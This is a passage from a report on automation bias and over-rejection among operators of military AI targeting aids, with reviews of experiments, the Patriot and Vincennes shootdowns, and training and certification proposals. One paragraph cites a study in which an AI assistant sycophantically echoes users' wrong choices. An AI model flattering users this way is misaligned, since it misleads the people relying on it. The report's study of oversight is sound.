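Adding an explanation to each recommendation may not help. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that the most effective design measures get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A label such as "turret detected" can make an analyst feel they have checked the vehicle without giving them any new information about it.

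### Missing what the machine did not flag

When a model misses a target, the operator has no recommendation to disagree with. The screen looks the same whether the road is empty or the model has failed to recognise the lorry on it. Operators come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is there, and look elsewhere.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita illustrate this with Tesla's Autopilot. Shortly before the system's first fatal crash in the United States, in 2016, the company's president wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. In the crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but Autopilot could not warn him about a trailer it had not detected.

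Imagery analysts also have a good reason not to check the vehicles a model doesn't flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the model flagged 585, of which 90 were launchers, and missed ten launchers among the other 9,415. At ten minutes per vehicle, checking the flagged vehicles takes about 65 minutes per launcher found, while checking the rest would take about 157 hours per launcher. An analyst who skips the unflagged vehicles is doing what most commanders would order. Skipping them becomes automation bias when the analyst or the commander then reports that the area is clear.

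Operators get little feedback about these misses. They usually learn of one only if the launcher fires or another sensor detects it, so a long run of quiet shifts can make a model seem more reliable than it is.

### Rejecting right advice

People also reject advice they should take. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. An operator who sees one bad nomination on Monday may distrust the aid for the rest of the week, although its error rate has not changed. People tend to become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and those who are very confident in their own ability can dismiss good advice.

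Overriding a machine when the stakes are high can sometimes increase the risk. On American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue that simply putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The example favours her argument because a catapult launch is a narrow physical task that the Navy repeats constantly under similar conditions, whereas target nomination is neither narrow nor repeatable in that way.

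Operators rarely get into trouble for rejecting correct advice. If an analyst rejects a correct flag and the lorry drives away, probably nobody learns that it was carrying a missile, whereas a wrong strike kills people and leads to an inquiry. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the outcome is the same, which they see as one reason automation bias gets more attention than algorithm aversion. This uneven attention is partly justified for strikes, because a unit can often look at a lorry again but cannot undo an attack on it, though it is much harder to justify for warnings of an approaching missile.

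### Knowledge of AI and willingness to change an answer

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI judge its advice better. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including China and Russia. Participants used features such as the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds.

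Participants answered first in each of the ten rounds. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep their answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn then scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident. In their account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable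 rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve is weak evidence for the last part of that account. It includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures how willing people were to change their answers, not how often they were misled by wrong advice. A 16% switching rate among experts can't by itself show good judgement if a 20% rate among novices shows aversion.

There were also very few experts. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions. The 16% appears to be the value of the fitted curve at an overall background score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for novices.

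An appendix to the study contains more direct evidence. It covers only cases where people switched from a wrong answer to a right one after good advice, or from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that AI background helps people tell good advice from bad, although the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is again based on few people.

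General trust in AI also affected how people used information about the particular aid. Participants with above-average trust switched substantially more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested. Those with less trust paid little attention to the description. A unit that publishes good test results for its decision aid may therefore persuade mainly the operators who were already inclined to trust it.

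### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure mistakes as well as switching, they looked at the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the aircraft against a guide. The table shows their main results for AI advice, with one estimate added in the last row.

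| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials, from a statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, share of all trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch after right advice, share of right-advice trials, estimated | about 89% | about 90% |

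The first two rows look inconsistent because they have different denominators. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. This is close to 516, so the 516 trials evidently include both right and wrong advice. The cadets could follow wrong advice only in the roughly half of trials where the advice was wrong, so their 20 mistakes come to nearly 8% of those trials. The model uses only those trials and adjusts for differences between the groups, which gives 8.3%.

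The study counts an error only if the participant switched answers, so planners should not treat 8.3% as the rate at which cadets wrongly accept advice. A cadet might mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, see the algorithm make the same mistake, and keep the answer. The study seems to count this as correctly rejecting bad advice, although in an operation the cadet would have accepted a wrong recommendation.

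The same problem is worse in the figures for rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts don't fit that description. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of these as rejections. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of these trials they had probably given the right answer before seeing the advice. The researchers appear to have counted a cadet as averse to algorithms even if the cadet correctly answered "enemy", saw that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer.

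The near-identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% therefore don't show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to machine advice. They also don't support the paper's conclusion that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. The civilians identified only 52% of practice aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, so their first answers probably matched right advice less often, and more of their unchanged answers would have been real rejections. The cadets may well have been less averse. Counting only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer would show whether they were.

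The evidence for a difference in following wrong advice is much stronger. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, and the model adjusts for sex, age, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

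The study did not randomly assign people to attend West Point, so any differences between the cadets and the civilians may have other causes. The academy selects its cadets, 236 of the 529 invited took part, and future officers have an obvious reason to take aircraft identification seriously. The civilians came from nine countries and were surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, since the task stayed the same and most people still know little about AI. But they accept that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 accounts for some of the cadets' higher background scores. That exposure could also have made the cadets more familiar with AI's mistakes.

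The cadets were also much better at the task, and someone who can identify an aircraft needs advice less. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The model's other results make the training explanation less convincing. If lessons about AI protected the cadets, people with more background in AI should have made fewer mistakes, but background had no statistically significant effect once the model separated cadets from civilians. Trust in AI had no significant effect either. The cadets probably made fewer mistakes because of something the survey didn't measure well, which could be military training, motivation or selection.

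Cadets did seem to show good judgement in one respect, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The comparable civilians switched at about the same rate under either description. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, but participants could not have known that. Operators should respond to test results, as long as those results are true.

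The experiment also differs from operations in ways that probably make the cadets look better. They gave an initial answer before seeing any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the box and the vehicle together. The advice was wrong about half the time, and Lyell and Coiera's finding implies that people would be less alert with an aid that almost never failed. The researchers also could not test whether people overlook things the machine fails to flag, because participants in the rounds without advice gave an answer and moved on.

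There is less evidence about serving officers. In 2025 Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which respondents judged descriptions whose features were varied at random. According to Kahn and colleagues, his work, including an earlier study of cadets he wrote with Robert Sparrow, shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. That attitude is encouraging, but a survey of attitudes can't show how many wrong recommendations an officer would let through. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) distinguishes between asking people how much they trust a system and observing whether they act on its advice. The West Point results support this distinction, because participants' stated trust in AI did not predict who followed the wrong advice.

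### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

Two disasters show operators making these mistakes in war. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser with the AEGIS air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. Neither system depended on a learned model to classify aircraft, but the operators faced the same task of judging a machine's output in very little time.

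| | Patriot battery, Kuwait, March 2003 | USS Vincennes, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A missile coming towards the battery | Accurate data on a climbing aircraft |
| What was really there | A British Tornado returning to base | Iran Air Flight 655 |
| What the crew did | Accepted the classification and fired | Reported a descending F-14 fighter and fired |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Less than five minutes |
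| Service's general approach | Trust the system and engage early | Have sailors identify aircraft themselves |

The British inquiry into the first Patriot shootdown, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a long series of failures. The Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began descending towards its base.

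The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

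Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the Patriot shootdowns as a case of automation bias that the Army built into its organisation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the wrong target.

It is harder to call the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado biased. They had little information for judging the accuracy of the machine's classification, and the one check they could make appeared to confirm it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded they had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing rules. A more sceptical crew might have waited a few seconds longer, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.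 The people who set the criteria, wrote the doctrine and deployed the battery without its communications had more opportunity to prevent the mistake.

The machine's data on the Vincennes were right. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. A crew member picked up a signal that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the crew had to move the query area by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat centre challenged the F-14 label.

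Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was still climbing. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Three other people on watch supported the mistaken reading, but the investigation couldn't establish that they had reached it independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their agreement added no evidence that the reading was correct.

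Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew didn't seem to recognise the information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin go further and cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected a correct identification. The official record doesn't support that. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that AEGIS could not identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. The crew overrode correct altitude data, but nothing in his review suggests they did so out of distrust of the computer. They seem to have misread or misreported the data while expecting an attack.

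The display made this easier. The chairman recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that the most important data stand out. He also doubted that the altitude report had determined the captain's decision, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual height. He may be right, but the military whose ship had fired conducted the review, and it placed the main responsibility on Iran.

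The Army and Navy differed, but less than it first appears. Patriot and AEGIS have similar automatic modes. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Army's guidance and training favoured the machine's decision, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, even when the system could do it automatically. The manual they quote to show the Navy's approach dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained.

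The same manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises having friendly aircraft take a look. If there is no time for that and the aircraft doesn't give the correct reply, the manual tells sailors to assume it is an enemy. A Navy crew following that instruction in Kuwait could have fired on the Tornado too, because its transponder wasn't replying and they would have had only a minute.

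## What to teach operators and how

Operators need to learn to tell when a system's advice is right and when it is wrong, which is harder to teach than general trust or distrust. The US Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, but teaching them to distrust it would not have solved the problem. The best-tested way to begin teaching operators to judge the advice is to let them see the system fail during practice.

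### Failures during training

Most of the controlled evidence comes from one research group in Berlin and one simulation, AutoCAMS, in which the participant monitors a spacecraft's life support system that normally runs automatically. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and recommends a repair. The participant can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but has to click to see each reading, which disappears after ten seconds, and has two minor tasks to do at the same time. The experimenters script the aid's errors, so it isn't a learned model, but the participant's job is similar to that of an analyst deciding how carefully to check a yellow box.

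In the group's first training experiment, with 24 participants, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice, while the rest were only told that it might fail. The trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite failure. They gave 23 engineering students four hours of practice without the aid and, on another day, taught them to use it. They warned everyone that the aid could fail and needed cross-checking. For about half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten practice faults. All the students then worked with it for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, but later missed two and misdiagnosed the last one.

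| Error in the test | Students who had seen misses in practice | Students who had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Having seen the aid miss two faults in practice made a very large difference the first time it missed one in the test. By the second miss, the other students had also experienced one, and the gap had almost disappeared. But the students who had seen misses in practice still believed the aid's diagnoses as readily as everyone else. The groups were tiny (the 18% and 80% appear to be 2 students out of 11 and 8 out of 10), so the exact sizes of the differences mean little.

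In a later experiment, 45 participants took the test a week after training. Again, those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow its wrong diagnoses. Analysts learning Maven should therefore practise with both incorrect boxes and vehicles the software failed to box. If the software also recommends munitions, they also need to see bad recommendations.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger test with 88 engineering students, all of whom had passed a test of their manual skill and been warned to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the students who had already seen the aid fail (4.5%) followed this last diagnosis, compared with nine of the others (20.4%). These numbers are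 small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study is also weak evidence of how long the benefit lasts, because the two failures were at most a couple of hours apart.

Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A trainer who measured only how long analysts spent on each image, or how many sources they opened, would miss this kind of error.

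### A course in seven steps

These experiments cover only part of what an operator needs to learn. A fuller course could have seven steps, although there is little evidence for some of them.

The course should start with where the particular model's training images came from and where testers found it weak. Trainees can then look at 50 new images and mark the ones they expect the model to get wrong before they see its answers. A trainee who does no better than chance doesn't yet know the model. In its table of earlier experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates descriptions of how accurate an AI is in a given context from general warnings about its output. The descriptions should be more useful to an operator, because an analyst who knows that the model misses vehicles under nets knows where to look, whereas a warning that AI can make mistakes applies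 equally to every image.

Trainees then learn to read probabilities. The trainer can describe the 585 flags from the launcher example and ask how many are launchers. Many people will guess far more than the correct answer, 90. The trainer then halves the number of launchers in the area and asks again. People generally find these problems easier with counts than with percentages, so the exercise should use counts of vehicles. The Berlin experiments didn't test whether such lessons change what people do at a screen.

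The third skill is to form a judgment before seeing the advice. In training, the software can hide its box until the trainee has recorded what the vehicle is and how sure they are. The trainer can then see whether the advice improved the answer or made it worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar system for medicine and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis.

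With a chatbot, trainees also have to keep their first answer out of the conversation. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario and then consulted an AI assistant. The more wrong items they started with, the more wrong items the assistant recommended, and people whose own errors the assistant repeated finished with worse rankings. An officer who types "I think they are withdrawing, do you agree?" probably won't get an independent opinion. Judging before consulting the system takes time, and nobody can do it for 10,000 vehicles. A unit could require it for every flag in training and for a random sample of flags in service.

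The fourth step is to check the advice against an independent source. The trainer gives the trainee a target nomination with two supporting reports, one of which only repeats footage from the same drone. The trainee has to trace each report to its sensor and discard the duplicate. Because people can look at information without taking it in, trainees should also write down what the independent source showed before they approve anything.

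A model's written explanation does not independently confirm its answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares professional tutors with paid online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

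Fifth, operators learn to recognise distribution shift and deception. Halfway through a session, the trainer switches to images from another season or sensor without warning and records how many images each trainee gets through before stopping. Another group plays the enemy, using nets and decoys, and the groups then swap. Trainees also need to know how many errors are normal. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make two or more errors in about 9% of batches of ten, but three or more in only about 1%. Two errors are therefore a reason to look more closely, and three are a good reason to stop. There is little controlled evidence for this step, because the Berlin experiments used isolated failures, whereas a shift causes repeated ones.

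Sixth, trainees practise rejecting wrong advice and reporting the error. The trainer mixes deliberately wrong recommendations with correct ones that look odd, and scores the trainee on both. Each rejection needs a short report with the image, the software version and the reason. A maintainer should answer each report, or trainees will learn that reporting is pointless.

This step also has to deal with people who reject too much of the AI's advice. In *Weak Human, Strong Force*, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) describe an F-16 system that takes over the controls to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Early versions pulled up when there was no danger, so many pilots switched the system off. Pilots continued to distrust it after it became reliable, and most missions flew with it on only after policy mandates and a turnover of pilots. In a later research programme, one pilot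 kept disabling an AI before it could act. Phillips-Levine and colleagues would retrain such people and, if they keep overriding the AI without cause, remove them from work that involves it. That is reasonable only if somebody checks the overrides against what happened, because the operator who rejects the most advice may be the only one who has noticed a problem.

Finally, trainees do the whole task without the aid. They should also do this at the start of the course, as the Berlin participants did, because someone who can't recognise a launcher can't tell when a box is wrong.

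People get worse at working unaided if they stop practising. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with aids like those in the earlier work. People who had used the most automated aid did worse when they had to return to manual control. The loss could be larger in service, because an analyst may use Maven for years and an experiment is short. Units should practise without the aid on ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, because the aid takes over the ordinary cases, and new analysts learn from those what a lorry normally looks like. These experiments don't show how often a unit should practise, but it can find out by retesting some analysts after one month and others after three.

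### Whether any course can cure automation bias

Dietrich Manzey, who worked on the Berlin experiments, also co-wrote the best-known case against expecting much from training. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and training does not remove those tasks.

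A trial with doctors fits this view. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes its design, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the outcome. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and the other group suggestions with serious errors inserted. The group given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

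Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 participants had training and the trial tested access to a language model. But the first trial shows that 20 hours of teaching, voluntary use and a medical degree together were not enough to protect doctors from deliberately planted errors.

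Parasuraman and Manzey are probably right that no course prevents automation bias, but the drop from 20.4% to 4.5% after students experienced one failure suggests that training can reduce it, at least for a few hours. Whether the reduction is enough depends on the operation. Even if this result from students dealing with spacecraft also held for analysts dealing with lorries, a rate of 4.5% would be more than twice the limit for a strike in the launcher example. It would be low enough for sending a drone to take another look.

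If complacency comes from competing tasks, an analyst who catches every seeded error in a quiet classroom may miss most of them during a night shift with three chat windows open. Training exercises should include the radio calls, reports and interruptions of the real job.

### Warnings that make people reject good advice

A lecture on automation bias may only make people reject more advice, both right and wrong, which can look like vigilance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and they overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so most of their overrides were mistakes.

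They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right in at most about 64% of trials, compared with 75% for someone who always followed the AI. Varying how much detail the interface gave changed how often people followed the AI, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment did not test warnings, but a warning could easily have the same effect.

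An invented example shows when that would matter. The operator in the launcher example accepted 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. Suppose that, after a stern lecture, the operator accepts only 80% and 5%. Then 72 launchers and about 25 other vehicles pass the review, and precision rises from 63% to 74%. A trainer who looked only at wrongful acceptance would call the lecture a success. But if the unit is sending drones, and missing a launcher is nine times as bad as wasting a flight, the net benefit falls from 80 to about 69. If the unit is planning strikes, and hitting the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the net benefit improves from −360 to about −151, which is still worse than doing nothing.

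Trainers should report how often each trainee accepts wrong advice from the system and how often the trainee accepts correct advice. If both rates fall, the trainee has become more cautious. If the trainee accepts wrong advice less often while the rate for correct advice stays high, the trainee has become better at the job.

A short talk about bias can explain to operators why they will face seeded errors, but it shouldn't replace those errors. The military writers Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, expect more from such teaching. They want operators to study how people come to trust machines as well as what the machines can't do. They cite drivers who drove faster and closer to the car in front once they had anti-lock brakes, and say road safety research has repeatedly proven that people who know about this tendency can correct it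 in themselves. The Berlin results give reason to doubt this, because 80% of the students who had only been explicitly warned to check the aid still overlooked the first fault it missed.

### General courses, system training and handlers

Armed forces can teach AI in general, teach one system, or pair an operator with one system for a long time. A general course costs little per person and stays useful when the software changes, which matters when over a million people have access to a chatbot. But in the Berlin experiment, people who learned that an aid could miss faults did not apply that lesson even to the same aid's diagnoses, so it seems optimistic to expect operators to apply a general AI course to a particular targeting system.

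How much operators should know about their system is disputed. Phillips-Levine and colleagues think it depends on how much time the operator has. A pilot with a missile approaching has no time to second-guess the software. Once it has proved reliable, the pilot mostly needs to know what it can do and to trust it. An intelligence analyst has more time and needs to know more. In their example, software infers from refinery maintenance notices and tanker delays that a hostile country is preparing economic blackmail. The analyst can't judge this inference without knowing which delays the software counted and how unusual they are.

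The advice for the analyst is right. The advice for fast decisions works for the F-16 system because no adversary disguises the ground. It works less well for identifying aircraft. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide had no time to investigate the computer's classification, so it was more important for the crew to know beforehand how broad the criteria were.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers should be paired much more closely with the opaque AI they use, as handlers are with combat assault dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but learns from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave. The future operator would join while developers were still training the model, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the operator would decide whether conditions were safe for using the AI and would answer for the results. Afterwards,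 the operator would help technicians find faults and would have a say in any retraining.

Wood offers this as a sketch and reports no experiment. He admits that the comparison with dogs has limits. Unlike a dog's mistake, one model's mistake can spread through a network to many weapons. Models also fail because of bad data or enemy interference rather than fear or frenzy. Wood adds that soldiers may become too attached to their machines, citing a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. He proposes pairing the soldier with the program, which can move to another machine, so that the soldier can accept losing the hardware.

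His central claim is that familiarity gives handlers reliable gut feelings about when the AI will fail. His own comparison with pets casts doubt on this. He says owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animals will do. Familiarity seems to increase trust more reliably than it improves predictions. Good instincts also require quick feedback, which analysts rarely get, and each software update makes some of what a handler has learned out of date.

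Letting operators try to break the model is a very good idea even if nobody thinks of the software as a comrade. Maven's 100,000 users can't all sit in on its development, but one or two people from each large unit could, and they could turn the failures they found into exercises for everyone else. They would repeat this work after each update, before the unit relied on the new version.

### Users, commanders and maintainers

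People who work with a decision aid need different versions of the course depending on their role. A commander decides what the unit does with hundreds of boxes and rarely looks at a single one. Maintainers look after the model, its data feeds and its updates. The table shows the seven steps adapted to each role.

| Step | Users | Commanders | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model fails | Predict its errors on local images | Ask what evidence shows that it works here | Keep a list of failures and retest after updates |
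| Probabilities and base rates | Estimate how many flags in a batch are right | Decide how sure the unit must be for each action | Correct the scores when the base rate changes |
| Judging first | Record an answer before the box appears | Ask what staff thought before they saw the output | Provide a setting that hides the output |
| Independent check | Trace each report to its sensor | Turn down nominations without a second source | Record which data feed each output |
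| Shift and deception | Notice repeated errors and stop | Order a halt and accept the delay | Compare incoming data with the training data |
| Rejecting and reporting | Catch seeded errors and keep correct advice | Protect people who reject advice in good faith | Answer every report |
| Working without the aid | Do the task by hand at set intervals | Run a headquarters exercise with the aid off | Practise returning to an earlier version |

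Commanders also need practice questioning their own staff, because staff members who agree may only be repeating one another, as perhaps happened on the USS Vincennes. A trainer can have three staff members confirm a nomination when only one of them has looked at the image, and see whether the commander asks what each of them saw.

### What armed forces teach now

Existing programmes mostly teach people about AI or how to operate a product. The courses that Phillips-Levine and colleagues recommended to the Pentagon in 2022 included the Naval Postgraduate School's "Harnessing AI" and one from MIT's AI Accelerator. West Point teaches cadets about AI and military decisions, but the aircraft identification experiment can't show whether that teaching works.

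The Pentagon offered staff free training when it launched GenAI.mil, and the Marine Corps has put training materials for Maven online. Britain's JSP 936 isn't a syllabus, and the 2023 Political Declaration promises training without specifying hours or content.

Christianson and colleagues suggest following military aviation, where aircrew are trained and evaluated throughout the year. They also want forces to introduce AI in phases. Their example is the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which plans to start by using machine learning to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, a job that can take years, so that engineers and operators get used to the technology before using it to react to an enemy in real time. This is sensible, but the plan doesn't show whether they will become better at catching errors.

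No armed force appears to have published a controlled test of its operator training, but medical schools have begun to study their teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot in a purpose-built application.

A military trial would be easy to organise. Half the trainees would practise with seeded errors while the other half spent the same time in a lecture. A month later, everyone would take the same test, which would mix wrong and correct advice. If each person received one wrong recommendation, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful acceptance from 20% to 10%. GenAI.mil has far more regular users than the trial would need.

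## Qualifying operators and certifying units

An operator can finish a course and still approve wrong boxes, so a unit needs to test people before relying on them. Probasco and colleagues (2025) propose doing this at two levels. Qualification permits one person to use a decision aid in a particular role, and certification does the same for a whole unit.

### CSET's proposals

Operators would study the aid in a classroom, experiment with it where mistakes do no harm, and then gain experience on the job. Those involved in lethal decisions would also take an examination tailored to their role, so an analyst who confirms vehicles and an officer who approves strikes would answer different questions. The unit commander would then grant the qualification. The full paper offers these examinations as an option, but CSET's online summary recommends them.

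A unit of qualified people can still supervise badly, for example because its night shift has no access to a second sensor. Probasco and colleagues therefore want leaders to certify that the organisation as a whole can carry out the commander's intent with the aid. Because conditions in the field keep changing, they would repeat the assessment often or even continuously. The unit would keep logs and consider sharing performance figures with data scientists, testers and operations analysts. But a log usually shows only that an analyst approved a box, not whether the vehicle was a launcher, so the unit can't calculate a wrongful acceptance rate from logs alone.

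Each unit would also have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on existing weapons-safety or workplace-safety officers. The officer would answer operators' questions, pass on new research, and record software flaws and user mistakes in a central repository. Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers, the subject of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), work well above unit level. The US Army might fill some of the unit posts from its new career track for AI officers, but The Decoder's *US Army creates dedicated AI officer career track* reports that the Army wants those specialists to speed up decisions, improve logistics and support robots.

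The weak point is that the commander who grants the qualification also needs the operators. A commander who fails three of eight analysts has five left to cover every shift. The responsible-AI officer works for the same commander. It would be safer for people outside the unit to write and mark the examination. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and those teams could do this.

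### An examination that measures supervision

Probasco and colleagues don't specify the examination's content or pass mark. In one workable design, the examiner plants wrong recommendations among correct ones, then counts how many wrong ones the operator accepts and how many correct ones the operator rejects. Without the second count, an operator who rejected everything would pass.

The number of seeded errors depends on what the examiner wants to show. Let p be the operator's true wrongful acceptance rate. The operator catches any one seeded error with probability 1 − p and, if the errors are independent, catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an operator who lets through 10%, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Someone who does catch all 29 therefore either has a rate below 10% or has been luckier than such an operator would be one time in 20. This is what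 it means to show the limit with 95% confidence. In general, the examiner needs the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which rearranges to n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is close to 3/p. The same reasoning gives the last column of the table, which is for an examination that allows one mistake.

| Limit on wrongful acceptance | Seeded errors needed if the operator accepts none | Seeded errors needed if the operator may accept one |
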